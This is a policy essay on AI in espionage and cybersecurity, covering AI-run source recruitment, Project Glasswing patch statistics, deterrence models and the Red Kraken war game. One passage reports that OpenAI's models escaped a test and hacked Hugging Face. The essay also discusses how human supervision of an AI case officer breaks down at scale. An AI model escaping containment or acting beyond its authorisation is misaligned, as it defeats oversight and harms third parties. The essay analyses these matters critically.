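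There are good reasons to agree with him. The 98 percent figure is near the top of a wide range. *Deception detection with machine learning* (2023) reviewed 81 studies, 32 of which used facial expressions or similar cues. Their results varied greatly, and the best reached 97 percent. Micro-expressions are a weak signal. *LegalEye* (2025), a study of testimony in court, leaves them out because, in earlier research, only about 22 percent of participants showed any, and detecting deception from them alone worked little better than chance. *Automated Deception Detection from Videos* (2023) adds that honest people show them too. The 98 percent model combined several cues, so these findings don't refute its result, but they suggest that most of its accuracy came from the other cues.

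The setting matters even more, because in a typical experiment researchers tell volunteers when to lie, and a volunteer who fails loses little. An honest source in a hostile capital may be visibly terrified, while a practised liar may look calm. A source who sincerely repeats a false rumour is not lying. People have beaten older methods too. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer, passed two polygraph tests while he was selling secrets to Moscow.

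Software could still judge a source's honesty better than people do. *Artificial Intelligence can Recognize Whether a Job Applicant is Selling and/or Lying* (2026) reports that AI identified dishonest job applicants far more accurately than human interviewers did, but outperforming an interviewer is a low standard for a decision that someone's life depends on.

The loss of accuracy would matter greatly with "walk-ins", people who turn up at an embassy and offer secrets. Mulligan says some of the best sources began this way, but most walk-ins are disturbed, lying or sent by a hostile service. He proposes that an AI system handle the first contact, so officers do not reveal themselves to the wrong people. If 5 of 100 walk-ins were genuine, a test that is right 98 percent of the time would pass all or nearly all of the five, along with about two of the others. A test that is right 70 percent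 of the time would turn away one or two of the genuine ones and pass 28 or 29 of the others. A station could sensibly use such a test to decide what precautions to take, but not whom to reject.

### The Digital Case Officer

SCSP's 2025 proposal would give AI a much larger role. It opens with a fictional example, written by a language model and set in 2028. A system called MARA searches public, commercial and secret data and picks out a foreign ministry researcher, code-named ALMOND, who has been anonymously questioning his country's research ethics online. With an officer's permission, MARA starts a conversation with him on a technical message board under an invented identity. After a week, ALMOND offers a secure way to stay in touch. The officer takes over and meets him while posing as a corporate recruiter, receiving prompts from MARA through a wearable device.

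The proposal is meant to solve two problems. The first is that an officer has time to cultivate only a few people, whereas software could keep up dozens or hundreds of conversations for months and keep a full record of each. The second is that city cameras can record an officer on the way to meet a source. With software, much of the risky early work would happen before the two meet in person.

SCSP wants a person to approve the choice of each target, the decision to recruit and any dangerous task. The system would log every message, and a named officer would be responsible for its actions. A separate counterintelligence officer would look for signs that a rival was manipulating it. The group also recommends starting with pilot projects and having outsiders attack the system regularly to find its weaknesses.

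Supervision would limit how many conversations the system could run. If an officer needed ten minutes a day to review each one, 300 conversations would require 50 hours of reading every day. One officer could properly supervise perhaps 40. Beyond that, the officer would have to trust the system's own summaries, which would make it harder to notice the behaviour SCSP most fears, such as exploiting a bereavement or pretending to be in love with the target.

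A security service that identifies a case officer may find a handful of sources, but hackers who reached MARA's logs could find everyone it had ever approached. SCSP recognises this danger and would keep the system on secure networks, which would not protect it against decoys. A foreign service could create hundreds of fake ALMONDs and learn from each conversation how the Americans choose and approach people.

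The largest uncertainty is whether potential sources would respond. Officials everywhere have learned from the fake consultancies to suspect friendly strangers with interesting offers, and a Chinese scientist has at least as much reason for suspicion as an American one. SCSP acknowledges that sources may need direct contact with a person, and that a source who discovered that a friend was a machine might feel betrayed and stop cooperating. Mulligan, who is keen on AI as an adviser, said in Defense One's *AI may revive old-school tradecraft even as it transforms intelligence work* that an "essential human element" would have to remain for the foreseeable future.

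### Mulligan's case that human sources gain value

The Cipher Brief quotes the columnist David Ignatius as predicting that "human spies in the field will become rare", but Mulligan argues that AI will make them more valuable, for three reasons.

His economic argument starts from the falling price of technical collection. Satellite pictures once required a space programme, and now anyone can buy them. He expects AI to make other kinds of technical intelligence widely available too, so that they give the United States less of an advantage over its rivals and the secrets that only people can reach matter more. He compares this to betting on horses, where gamblers who used statistics made fortunes in the 1980s, until everyone used them and the advantage went back to those with good judgement.

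The comparison with betting is only partly right. Bettors win money from each other, so a method that everyone has gives little advantage. But a picture of a Chinese missile base remains useful to Washington even if Beijing can buy pictures of American ones. AI also makes hacking easier, and officials write down many of their intentions in emails. Chinese hackers using ARTEX have reached such emails at foreign ministries. Human sources are left with a narrower role, such as reporting plans that leaders discuss only in person or getting into computers with no outside connection. Mulligan is right that someone with that access would be more valuable.

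He also expects AI to flood electronic channels with false information. In his example, a country hides its important phone calls among ten times as many fakes. An eavesdropper picking a call at random would have a one in eleven chance of getting a real one, but a source inside could say which were real. How much a source could help depends on what they know. Someone who knows which phone lines carry only fakes could rule out thousands of calls, while someone who took part in a few calls could vouch only for those. The country's own officials would also need a way to tell real calls from fakes, and a hacker might steal it. AI also helps sources invent reports, so false information would spread in human intelligence too, though more slowly, because an officer can question a source in person.

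Mulligan's remaining reason is that people will stop trusting electronic messages, so officers will need to communicate in other ways. The fraud cases support his premise. *Authorities accuse trio of using AI deepfakes to defraud $129M from businesses* (Kapko, 2026) describes three men accused of impersonating chief executives and lawyers to trick accounting staff into sending large payments. Mulligan argues that a dead drop, where a source leaves something in a hidden place for an officer to collect later, both delivers the information and shows whom it came from.

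But an intelligence officer is better protected against impersonation than an accountant who gets an unexpected call from the boss. The officer can give a source a device containing a secret key, and software can then check that each message came from that device. A cloned voice does not help anyone forge the key. Mulligan thinks AI might eventually undermine encryption itself, which would change this. Dead drops do not provide certainty either, because a security service that has arrested the source can make him fill the drop, or fill it itself. The more immediate danger of electronic contact is that somebody notices it, as happened to the CIA sources with the rarely used phones.

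### Whether officers can still meet their sources

Mulligan says his three reasons are largely independent, so if one is wrong the others still stand. But all three depend on officers being able to keep receiving information from sources without exposing them, and the surveillance that threatens cover also threatens that ability.

Officers traditionally take a long, indirect route to a meeting to find out whether anyone is following them. SCSP argues that this no longer works where cameras film the whole route. Dead drops do not fully solve the problem. Ignatius, whom Mulligan quotes, points out that cameras may record the officer's visit and the source's visit a week later, and software can afterwards look for a connection between the two visits.

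Mulligan proposes that officers choose sites using their own idiosyncratic judgement, because a rival's software may predict what American software would choose. He also relies on cover, which does little to protect an officer already on a list of suspects.

Officers can also meet less often. With invented figures, and treating each meeting as an independent risk, the chance that a security service exposes a source over two years might be:

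| Risk at each meeting | 24 meetings | 4 meetings |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 21% | 4% |
| 5% | 71% | 19% |

If better surveillance raises the risk per meeting from 1 to 5 percent, the officer has to cut the number of meetings from 24 to four or five to keep the source about as safe. The source then delivers less, and the officer has fewer chances to ask the questions that expose a fabricator.

Human sources could become both more valuable and rarer. Mulligan accepts this and says his argument holds even if the total supply of human intelligence falls. His argument counters the claim that spies will become useless, but it does not show that the United States will be able to recruit enough of them.

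The difficulty also varies by country and source. A scientist who attends conferences abroad can meet an officer in a city with fewer cameras, where the meeting looks like any other conversation between colleagues. An aide to a senior Chinese leader may need permission to leave the country. By Mulligan's reasoning, the aide's knowledge of the leader's intentions is the kind that gains most in value.

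## Defensive investment: finding and fixing flaws first

Analysts worried about these threats call for new spending, much of it on defence. They reason that an AI model that can find a software flaw for an attacker can also find it for the company that wrote the software, which can repair it before anyone exploits it. Meserole (2026) calls models used this way "friendly attackers" in *The AI Security Landscape*, testimony to Congress for an industry group whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI.

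The company has some advantages over attackers. It can search the software before releasing it, and one repair protects every customer who installs it. It also has the source code, while an attacker often has only the finished program. It loses that last advantage with open-source software, whose code anyone can read.

Finding flaws first helps more if attackers would have found the same ones. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and the owner and an attacker each use a model that finds 60. If the two sets are unrelated, the owner's repairs still leave the attacker about 24. If similar models find nearly the same 60, the repairs leave almost none. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, gives some evidence of overlap, counting 18 flaws in open-source software that developers had already patched when Anthropic reported them, presumably because somebody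 else had found them too.

### From a found flaw to a repaired machine

Finding a flaw protects nobody until people have confirmed it and written, tested and installed a fix. AI has sped up some of these steps far more than others.

Finding flaws is the step AI has sped up the most. While testing Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in version 150 of its Firefox browser. That was over ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with an earlier Claude model, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), a May progress report. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems and rated 400 of them serious.

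Confirming a flaw means reproducing it, judging how dangerous it is and checking whether anyone has already reported it. Anthropic pays six security firms to do this for flaws its models find in open-source software. According to Anthropic's (2026) running count, the firms had reviewed 6,376 findings by 2 November and confirmed 94.2 percent of them, so the models rarely report flaws that don't exist.

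They are much worse at judging how serious it is. Garrity of VulnCheck, a company that sells data on software flaws, looked at findings rated by both Claude and the software's maintainers, the people, often volunteers, who look after an open-source program. Claude rated 91.5 percent of the findings as high or critical, while the maintainers rated only 51.3 percent that way. Claude's ratings therefore give maintainers little help in deciding which flaws to fix first.

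In *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack*, Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026) propose that defenders build agents that carry out whole attacks on test systems, to show which flaws an attacker could really use. Defenders would confine these agents to monitored cyber ranges and use the results to train other agents that can only defend.

Models can also write fixes, though their record is mixed. In a 2025 contest run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, the best automated systems found 86 percent of the planted flaws but had a 68 percent success rate for repairs, according to the company SecurityPal (2026). Zhuo and colleagues reported in February that the best agents fixed 22.3 percent of the security flaws in one benchmark, compared with 78.8 percent of the ordinary software problems in another. Both results are older than Mythos Preview, so today's models probably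 do better. A fix can also create a new flaw. CSIS cites experts who warn that AI introduces vulnerabilities in over 10 percent of the code it writes.

Companies that repair their own code have moved quickly. Anthropic's code-scanning product, which used a model already on general sale, helped customers patch over 2,100 flaws in its first three weeks.

Testing and installing fixes remains slow where the software runs equipment that cannot easily be shut down. A model can write a test and run it on a copy of a web server in minutes, but a town with only one controller still has to wait for its contractor and for a night when demand is low.

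Fixes take even longer to reach users when manufacturers have built the flawed software into devices. Mythos Preview found a flaw in wolfSSL, a security library in billions of devices, that would have let an attacker set up a convincing copy of a bank's website. The library's developers have fixed it, but a company that built wolfSSL into a product must now release its own update, and the product's owner must install it. Anthropic counts a flaw as patched when the original developers release a fix, and acknowledges that users may not have installed it.

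Some industrial equipment cannot take updates because the manufacturer has stopped supporting it or no longer exists. Finding a flaw in this equipment does little to help its owner, and publishing the flaw may help attackers. The owner has to take the equipment off the internet or isolate it behind a gateway that blocks unexpected commands. AI can help a little. Meserole notes that agents can quickly write rules for detecting attempts to exploit a new flaw, and a utility can install those rules on the gateway without changing the equipment.

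### What Project Glasswing has found and fixed

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026 to give selected defenders access to its Mythos Preview model. It judged the model too dangerous for general release because no developer had safeguards strong enough to stop people misusing a model like it. The launch partners were Microsoft, Google, Amazon Web Services, Apple, the chip makers Nvidia and Broadcom, the security firms Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike, the network equipment maker Cisco, the bank JPMorganChase, and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. Anthropic also admitted more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software. It promised up to $100 million in credits for using the model and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups.

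After a month, the partners had together found more than 10,000 flaws that they rated high or critical. They have not published how many of those they repaired. Companies have good reason to keep quiet about open flaws, but their silence means that outsiders can measure repairs only in the open-source part of the project, which Anthropic runs itself. Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, recorded the count from May, which makes a comparison possible:

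| Open-source flaws | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Reported but not known to be patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |
| Share patched | 6% | 12% |

The share of flaws that had been patched doubled, but the backlog tripled. Between the two dates, Anthropic sent about 21 reports a day and maintainers patched about three flaws a day. At that patching rate, maintainers would need nearly four years to clear the November backlog, even if Anthropic sent no more reports.

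The backlog partly reflects how reports and patches are counted. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports to maintainers without an outside check, so some are probably mistaken. Anthropic may also miss patches that maintainers release without an announcement. However, of the 37,966 candidate flaws its models had identified by November, about 28,000 had gone to neither a security firm nor a maintainer.

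Anthropic reported in May that serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average. That average can only include flaws already patched, and at the time maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 serious flaws reported to them. Some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to design fixes.

In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security specialist Bruce Schneier called the project "a fantastic PR move". He objected that almost nothing had been patched, that Anthropic was withholding the details, and that Mythos Preview was no better than other models at finding flaws. The tests in which an agent running on GPT-5.5 often matched Mythos Preview for less money support his last point. Anthropic had opened a public ledger of the flaws it had reported or planned to report on the day of its May report, and has since added many more entries.

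The patch totals are approximate. Garrity found in late summer that Anthropic's summary listed 421 patched flaws, while the ledger listed only 202. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that three totals fell in November because many findings had turned out to be duplicates. Still, no plausible correction would show repairs keeping up with reports.

Mozilla fixed its 271 flaws because it employs people to work on Firefox. Many open-source maintainers are volunteers, and they received Anthropic's reports, an average of about seven per project, on top of many poor AI-generated ones. These cases are good evidence that AI can help owners secure their code if they have staff, and also evidence that finding more flaws does little for software that nobody is paid to maintain.

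### How long the head start lasts

Early access helps defenders only until attackers have an equally good model. AISI, the British testing institute, estimated that open-weight models were four to seven months behind the leading closed ones. Anthropic said in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2 June 2026) that it expected many rivals to have comparable models within six to 12 months. CSIS reports that, by most assessments, China either already had such models or would develop them in slightly less than a year.

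Whether that is long enough depends on how quickly flaws are reported and fixed. Anthropic normally gives maintainers 90 days before it publishes a flaw. If a maintainer uses all 90 and a utility takes another 60 to install the fix, the utility is protected from that flaw 150 days after the report. A four-month lead would end about 30 days before then, and a seven-month lead about 60 days after. But this assumes that Anthropic reports the flaw on the first day of the lead. Seven months after the launch, it had reported only 13 percent of its candidate flaws, so the lead may run out before maintainers hear of many of the rest.

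Zhuo and colleagues argue that restricting access stops working once a capable model is open-weight. Meserole worries about distillation, in which a developer trains a model on a stronger model's outputs and copies its abilities without its safeguards. Limiting a model's release gives rivals less output to copy, which may lengthen the lead over them, but it also means fewer defenders can use the model.

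### Who gets access, and who does not

In June, Project Glasswing added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including some in power, water and health care. Anthropic estimated that, for most of the partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Selecting partners by that standard would exclude a town of 4,000 people.

That is less unfair than it sounds, because the town does not write software and its two operators would have little use for a model that searches code. They benefit more if the company that makes their controller has access, and many of the June entrants were suppliers. But the town also needs someone to install the fix, and the project does not provide anyone to do it.

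Allies' access to Project Glasswing depends on the choices of Anthropic, an American company. Computer Weekly's *BT looks to strengthen network defences with Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that BT, the telecommunications company, was the first British firm to confirm that it had joined. Anthropic says it wants to extend the project to more countries. This also matters to the United States because a flaw in an ally's telephone network can expose American calls and military bases that use it.

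Other access schemes vet individual users. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber gives approved security specialists more capable tools, though Meserole did not tell Congress how many people had joined. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program lets professionals use its models without some of the safeguards that block hacking. All of these schemes are small compared with the hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers that Anthropic estimates will probably need the most advanced tools.

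Several newer programmes offer small utilities people and equipment as well as software:

- Abdullahi (2026), in *Project Watershed 250 Tests Texas Water Cyber Defenses*, describes a six-month White House pilot that gives Texas water utilities free AI tools, outside experts and red teaming, a form of penetration testing.
- Greig (2026), in *Tech trio launches $10 million initiative to help under-resourced utilities bolster cybersecurity*, reports that Accenture, Dragos and the SANS Institute will supply up to 500 utilities with monitoring tools, installation and training. Utilities with annual revenue under $100 million can apply, which the companies say covers 97 percent of them.
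- DiMolfetta (2026), in *Local water utilities are under cyber attack*, describes a security package that the National Rural Water Association and DEF CON Franklin, a volunteer project started by hackers, are designing for many utilities to copy.

By late November a new group was helping utilities in 26 states get free security services (Geller, 2026, *Water utilities in 26 states getting free cybersecurity help*). The count of states doesn't show how many of the country's 152,000 water systems have received them. None of these programmes is old enough to have shown that its members suffer fewer attacks.

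### The federal framework for reviewing new models

The federal government has also begun to shape early access. President Trump's 2 June order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, told agencies to design a voluntary framework within 60 days. A developer can ask whether a model in development counts as a "covered frontier model", and the director of the National Security Agency decides using a classified test of hacking ability. If the model qualifies, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, which the government helps to choose. The order rules out using these provisions to create a mandatory licence.

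The administration finished the framework by its 1 August deadline but did not disclose its contents or when companies would begin using it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had reportedly commented on a draft, but open-source developers were largely left out of the preview (Stan, 2026, *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*). Five Democratic senators asked for a public version, with a classified annex if necessary. As of 10 September, the administration had still not released a public version (CBS News, 2026, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*).

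The Trump administration later declined to give key documents to the Protect Democracy Project, a non-profit that had sued for them, despite a September agreement with the group, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

Publishing the test of hacking ability would help attackers measure and improve their tools, which is a good reason to keep it secret. That reason does not apply to the rest of the framework, such as who decides, how a developer can appeal and how the government picks trusted partners. Those rules would show whether a rural water association has any chance of getting access.

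The framework also excludes open models, according to Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The attackers who used ARTEX mostly ran it on Chinese models, some of them open-weight, and no American framework could make a Chinese developer submit a model before release. The government could still test open models as soon as they appear and warn defenders what the models can do.

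The review might also use up part of the head start. Private defenders cannot start searching for flaws until it ends, so if foreign developers advance independently, a 30-day review takes a quarter of a four-month lead. If foreign developers mostly copy American models by distillation, they cannot start copying a model until its release, so the review barely shortens the lead. CSIS supports a 30-day limit but wants the review to be as transparent as possible and compulsory for models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. It also wants the government to repair every flaw it finds during a review rather than keep some for espionage.

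Independent testers would make test results easier to trust. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reports that the White House recently asked officials at the Commerce Department's AI testing centre to report informally to a White House office. This might speed up decisions, but it might also let political staff influence which models pass.

### What the spending proposals would buy

CSIS wants Congress to pay for tools and experts at local utilities, and for the work of open-source maintainers. It also wants companies in Project Glasswing and other industry groups to help agencies set minimum security requirements, which would apply to federal software purchases and contractors six months later. CSIS doesn't estimate what any of this would cost. Google's charitable arm paid for the report, and Google, as a Glasswing partner, could help write rules that its competitors would have to meet.

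The evidence is strongest for paying maintainers, because their lack of time is holding up repairs. If each of the 4,458 unpatched reports took two days of work at $800 a day, clearing them would cost about $7 million. That is more than Anthropic donated to open-source security groups but only 7 percent of what it promised in credits. Credits can pay for a model to draft fixes, but someone who knows the program still has to decide whether to accept them. Funding can't immediately increase the number of people with that knowledge, but it could let volunteers who already have it spend more hours on the work.

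Federal purchasing standards would also affect much of the software sold to other customers, because suppliers rarely write a separate, less secure version for them. The standards would help least at small water plants, where the controllers may be decades old and the contractor may have no federal customers.

If all 500 places fill, the $10 million programme will spend about $20,000 on each utility. At that rate, covering the roughly 50,000 small water systems would cost about $1 billion, before annual costs. The real figure could be lower, because a village with one pump needs less than a company with $90 million in revenue, or higher, because the initial $20,000 may not cover years of monitoring.

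In an opinion article, *Anthropic’s ‘Mythos’ AI can hack nearly anything and we aren’t ready*, Walden (2026), a former acting national cyber director, calls for urgent investment in such operators but names no sum. DEF CON Franklin is seeking charitable grants to pay security companies to protect rural water systems. Its founder said the federal government would ultimately have to step in (Geller (2026), *Civil-society initiative will pay cybersecurity vendors to protect rural water systems*). The June order directed officials to look for money in existing grant programmes, and only for applicants developing AI that detects flaws.

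The recorded attacks support investing in inexpensive, basic security measures. The hackers who disrupted water systems in July 2026 did not need an undiscovered flaw. Changing default passwords and disconnecting the controllers would have stopped them, but a perfect search of the controllers' code would not have. Storm-0940 used stolen credentials, and Vapor Panda used keys that were years old.

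Disconnecting a controller also costs money. If operators lose remote access to a pump station and spend an extra hour a day driving to it, at $40 an hour, the town pays $14,600 a year. Many towns would do better to keep remote access but put the controller behind a gateway that requires a second proof of identity. The gateway is itself software that any attacker on the internet can reach. Searching code for flaws helps these towns most at the gateway, because gateway makers such as Cisco and Palo Alto Networks are using Mythos Preview on their own products. In May, Anthropic reported that Palo Alto Networks' latest release contained over five times as many patches as usual, which customers also have to install.

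## Offensive investment: disruption, deterrence and their limits

Better defences don't stop attackers from trying again, so some analysts want the United States to spend more on targeting the attackers themselves. American hackers can disrupt an attack before it starts, spy on the people planning it, or back up threats that deter them. These uses depend on different conditions, some of which AI makes harder to meet, but advocates tend to argue for offence as a whole.

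### Breaking up an operation

Disruption takes away something the attackers need, such as servers, passwords or money. It works for as long as they take to replace it.

In 2016, in Operation Glowing Symphony, American military hackers broke into the Islamic State's online accounts, changed the passwords and deleted propaganda. The New York Times reported the following year that the group had restored the material or moved it to other servers. The FBI had a similar experience with Volt Typhoon, the Chinese group that gained hidden access to American infrastructure. Around the end of 2023, with a court's permission, the FBI deleted malicious software from hundreds of American routers that the group used to disguise its traffic. Within a year, security researchers reported that the group was rebuilding the network.

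A short disruption can stop an attack if the attackers have a deadline. On the day of the 2018 midterm elections, Cyber Command cut the internet connection of a Russian company that ran fake social media accounts. A ransomware gang has no such deadline, so losing a week does it little harm.

Suppose attackers need R days to rebuild after each takedown, and defenders need F days to find the new servers and take them down too. Then

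share of time the attackers can operate = F / (F + R)

If defenders take 30 days to disrupt a criminal group's systems and the group takes 30 days to rebuild them, the group can operate half the time. If AI agents cut the rebuilding to three days, it can operate 91 percent of the time, unless the defenders speed up as well. *The End of the Gray Zone?* (Bahrami, Chang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar comparison between the speed of attack and the speed of recovery in wars between states. It predicts that AI will let an attacker do damage faster than the victim can repair it. If so, American AI agents could also keep a criminal group offline by attacking it again before it recovers. Two of the paper's five authors work for Dreadnode, a company that builds offensive AI agents.

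Attackers' AI agents can replace a seized server more easily than seized money. After Colonial Pipeline paid a ransom in 2021 to hackers whose attack had stopped its fuel deliveries, the FBI seized about $2.3 million of the payment. CSIS's *The Presidential Memo on Combating Transnational Cybercrime* recommends starting any larger programme with a pilot, such as seizing criminals' cryptocurrency.

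### Spying on attackers

Hidden access to an attacker's network can show whom the attacker plans to hit and how. The spying agency can then warn the targets, provided that it stays unnoticed and the targets can act in time. In an unusually good case, reported by the Dutch newspaper de Volkskrant in 2018, Dutch intelligence officers broke into the network of Cozy Bear, a Russian hacking group, in 2014 and could use a security camera to watch its members arrive. When the group attacked the State Department, the Dutch warned the Americans, who could then fight the intruders while the intruders' actions were being watched.

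AI may make this kind of spying more productive because agents write out their plans, much of which human hackers would keep in their heads. CrowdStrike learned how Vapor Panda worked by reading its agents' transcripts on a server that the group had left open.

Spying and disruption conflict, however. An agency that wipes a server can no longer read it, and the attackers learn that someone was inside. Officials therefore have to decide whether the warnings they could get from a server are worth more than taking it down.

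### What deterrence needs

Deterrence works on the attackers' decision. They could attack, but they expect the response to cost them more than they would gain. An attack is unattractive when

G < a × r × L

where G is what the attacker gains, a is the chance that the United States identifies the attacker, r is the chance that it then retaliates, and L is what the attacker would lose. With invented figures on an arbitrary scale:

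| Attacker | G | a | r | L | Expected loss (a × r × L) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large state in peacetime | 10 | 90% | 50% | 100 | 45 |
| State already at war with the United States | 10 | 90% | 50% | 10 | 4.5 |
| Small hidden group | 10 | 5% | 50% | 50 | 1.25 |

Only the first attacker has a reason to hold back. The state at war may have as much to lose as the first attacker, but the United States is already bombing it, so L includes only the added harm from a further response. The hidden group would suffer if caught, but the United States probably won't catch it.

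Threatening to hack back is also difficult because demonstrating a cyber capability can make it useless. A government can display its missiles and still use them later, but if it shows that it can switch off a rival's power station, the rival's engineers will look for the way in and close it. Bahrami and colleagues quote the conclusion that cyber operations are "better used than threatened", and they cite the 2023 strategy in which the Defense Department conceded that cyber capabilities held in reserve deter little by themselves.

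The United States can answer a cyberattack with sanctions, indictments or air strikes as well as with a cyberattack of its own. If Nakasone is right that this range of options makes governments cautious, most of the deterrence comes from military and economic power the country already has, and spending more on hackers would add little to it.

### How threats have worked so far

The best-known attempt to deter by hacking targeted the Russian power grid. In June 2019 The New York Times reported that Cyber Command had placed potentially disabling code inside it. National Security Council officials told the newspaper they had no security concerns about the details in its report, which suggests they did not mind Moscow reading them. President Trump called the report untrue and "a virtual act of treason".

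The Washington Free Beacon opinion column *A Cyberattack That Will Live in Infamy* credits Trump with scaring Moscow by selectively leaking such stories. The evidence for this is thin. Nobody has publicly blamed Russia for cutting off American electricity, either before or since 2019. Russian spying continued, as the SolarWinds intrusion into federal networks, which came to light in December 2020, showed. The record is equally consistent with the threat having deterred Russian sabotage and with Russia never having planned any.

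Deterrence did badly against Iran, which is a clearer test. Hackers affiliated with Iran attacked American controllers from March 2026, while the two countries were at war, and intelligence agencies think Iran was probably behind the July water attacks too. Even the Free Beacon's columnist concedes that the threat of retaliation has not fully protected the country. A supporter of deterrence could answer that the attackers mostly locked operators out, when altering the controllers' programs might have done more harm. But nobody outside Iran knows whether they held back or did as much as they could.

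Whether the United States has deterred China depends on the behaviour in question. The Cipher Brief's *America Is Digitally Fragile — and Our Adversaries Know It*, another opinion piece, argues that deterrence has failed below the level of armed conflict because stealing secrets and planting hidden access are cheap, deniable and rewarding. Volt Typhoon's intrusions support that view, but the group is not publicly known to have used its access to cause an outage, plausibly because China fears war. The article calls for continuous operations to disrupt Chinese planning and drain China's resources, with private hackers working under Cyber Command. This would replace the threat of punishment with constant disruption, which works only if the Americans can disrupt Chinese operations as fast as China rebuilds them.

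Small groups that AI has made capable are the hardest to deter. When they were weak, it hardly mattered that threats did not deter them. AI can give them more of a state's ability to attack without giving them a power grid, an economy or a capital city that could be hit in retaliation. Those who run open-weight models privately are also hard to identify, because no supplier can report them. Police can still deter some of these people with the threat of prison, but only if investigators catch enough of them.

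Some attacks may have no human attacker. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Deterring foreign governments could not have prevented that. A victim without OpenAI's records might also have blamed one of those governments.

### The Red Kraken war game

CSIS's *Red Kraken* describes an exercise simulating a cyberattack on American transport, which the think tank ran on 21 July, the day before OpenAI's disclosure became widely known. Members of the House homeland security committee and the House select committee on China took part. A bipartisan group played Washington. An AI agent, also called Red Kraken and trained on Chinese military doctrine and records of more than 150 Chinese cyber operations, played Beijing.

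The scenario began in the summer of 2027. China was holding its largest military exercise yet around Taiwan, effectively cutting the island off, and American intelligence had detected preparations for cyberattacks on the transport networks the United States would need to send forces. Beijing wanted to delay those forces and put domestic political pressure on the American government.

Each side had a limited number of tokens to divide among ten targets. Five were traditional: ports, systems for tracking ships, freight railways, airports and roads. The others involved AI or the information it relies on: stolen credentials, misinformation, manipulated sensors, software that optimises logistics, and prompt injection (hiding instructions in material an AI system will read). A side won a target in a move if it had placed at least three more tokens there than its opponent.

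| Move | Washington | Red Kraken |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Spread its defences across traditional targets and AI systems | Concentrated on West Coast ports |
| 2 | Protected the main transport hubs but left important commercial services exposed | Attacked the ports again, along with logistics software and the IT services that connect shippers, carriers, terminals and government customers |
| 3 | Kept defending many targets | Attacked undefended AI software that forecasts demand, schedules cargo and chooses routes |

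The first move disrupted the ports for roughly three to five days, while trains and aircraft kept running. Even a disruption that short would matter, because the ammunition and supplies for a war over Taiwan would have to pass through a few terminals, and officials would not know during those days whether it was a warning or the start of an attack. By the third move, the agent had switched from stopping cargo to corrupting the data used to route it.

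Benjamin Jensen and Emily Harding conclude that China could slow an American mobilisation without doing permanent damage, and that Washington should protect the commercial software behind military transport as well as the ports. They want federal contracts to require safeguards such as backups that nobody can alter and manual procedures. They also want Congress to renew the law on sharing cyber threat information for longer periods, and to fund more games with AI opponents, including games that test draft bills.

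The game is weaker evidence than claimed of how well a trained agent can imitate Beijing, because nobody can check the agent's choices against what China would do in a war that has not happened. The agent learned from documented operations, so its training data has the least information about those that China has managed to hide. The length of the port closure also came from the game's rules, not from a test on a real port.

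The attacker's success may have come more from moving second than from AI. Red Kraken chose its targets after Washington had placed its defences. Suppose each side has 20 tokens and the defender puts two on every target. An attacker who sees this can put five on each of four targets and win all four. A person could work this out on paper. Real attackers often have this advantage, which is a reason to take the result seriously, but the same result was possible before AI.

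In the published account, Washington only defends, so the exercise gives no evidence about whether disrupting Chinese hackers or threatening retaliation would have changed the outcome.

### American policy and money

The administration's seven-page cyber strategy, released on 6 March 2026, sets six priorities. The first is to shape adversaries' behaviour using the full range of defensive and offensive operations. The Congressional Research Service's *The Trump Administration's Cyber Strategy* (2026) notes that each priority resembles earlier government policy. The first Trump administration had already given military commanders more room to act in 2018, when it scrapped an Obama-era process that made agencies consult widely before a cyber operation.

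Congress's July 2025 budget law included $1 billion for offensive cyber operations, listed under the military's Indo-Pacific Command, and $250 million to expand Cyber Command's work on AI. The law devotes only a line to each, and Cyber Command discloses little about how its hackers use AI. Giving every small water system monitoring tools and training would also cost roughly $1 billion. The law does not force a choice between the two, but anyone who argues for more offensive money has to explain why the next billion would prevent more harm if spent on hacking Chinese networks than on protecting American water systems.

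The administration's plans for private companies changed several times. Bloomberg's *Trump Administration Turning to Private Firms in Cyber Offensive* (2025) reported in December that the administration was preparing to use companies against both criminal and state-sponsored hackers. In March, after the strategy appeared, the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, said he was not talking about companies "engaging in a cyber offensive campaign", according to CyberScoop. Five months later, the president authorised companies to take part in offensive cyber campaigns, but only against criminals.

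### What companies may now do

President Trump signed the authorisation, the White House's *Expanding Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026), on 12 August. The administration's main justification was that American consumers reported losing more than $20.8 billion to cyber-enabled crime in 2025. The memorandum creates a programme in which approved American companies may secretly enter the systems of foreign criminal groups, or disrupt and even destroy them. It has these limits:

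- One director from the Justice Department and one from the Department of Homeland Security review every operation, and the company needs written approval before it acts.
- The directors may not approve an operation that is likely to kill or seriously injure someone, or to count as a use of force under international law.
- A company that strays outside the approved limits, for example by targeting a computer in the United States, must stop and report it immediately.
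- The government can require each company to put up at least $1 million, which the company forfeits if it breaks its contract.
- The government reviews each company's place in the programme at least once a year.

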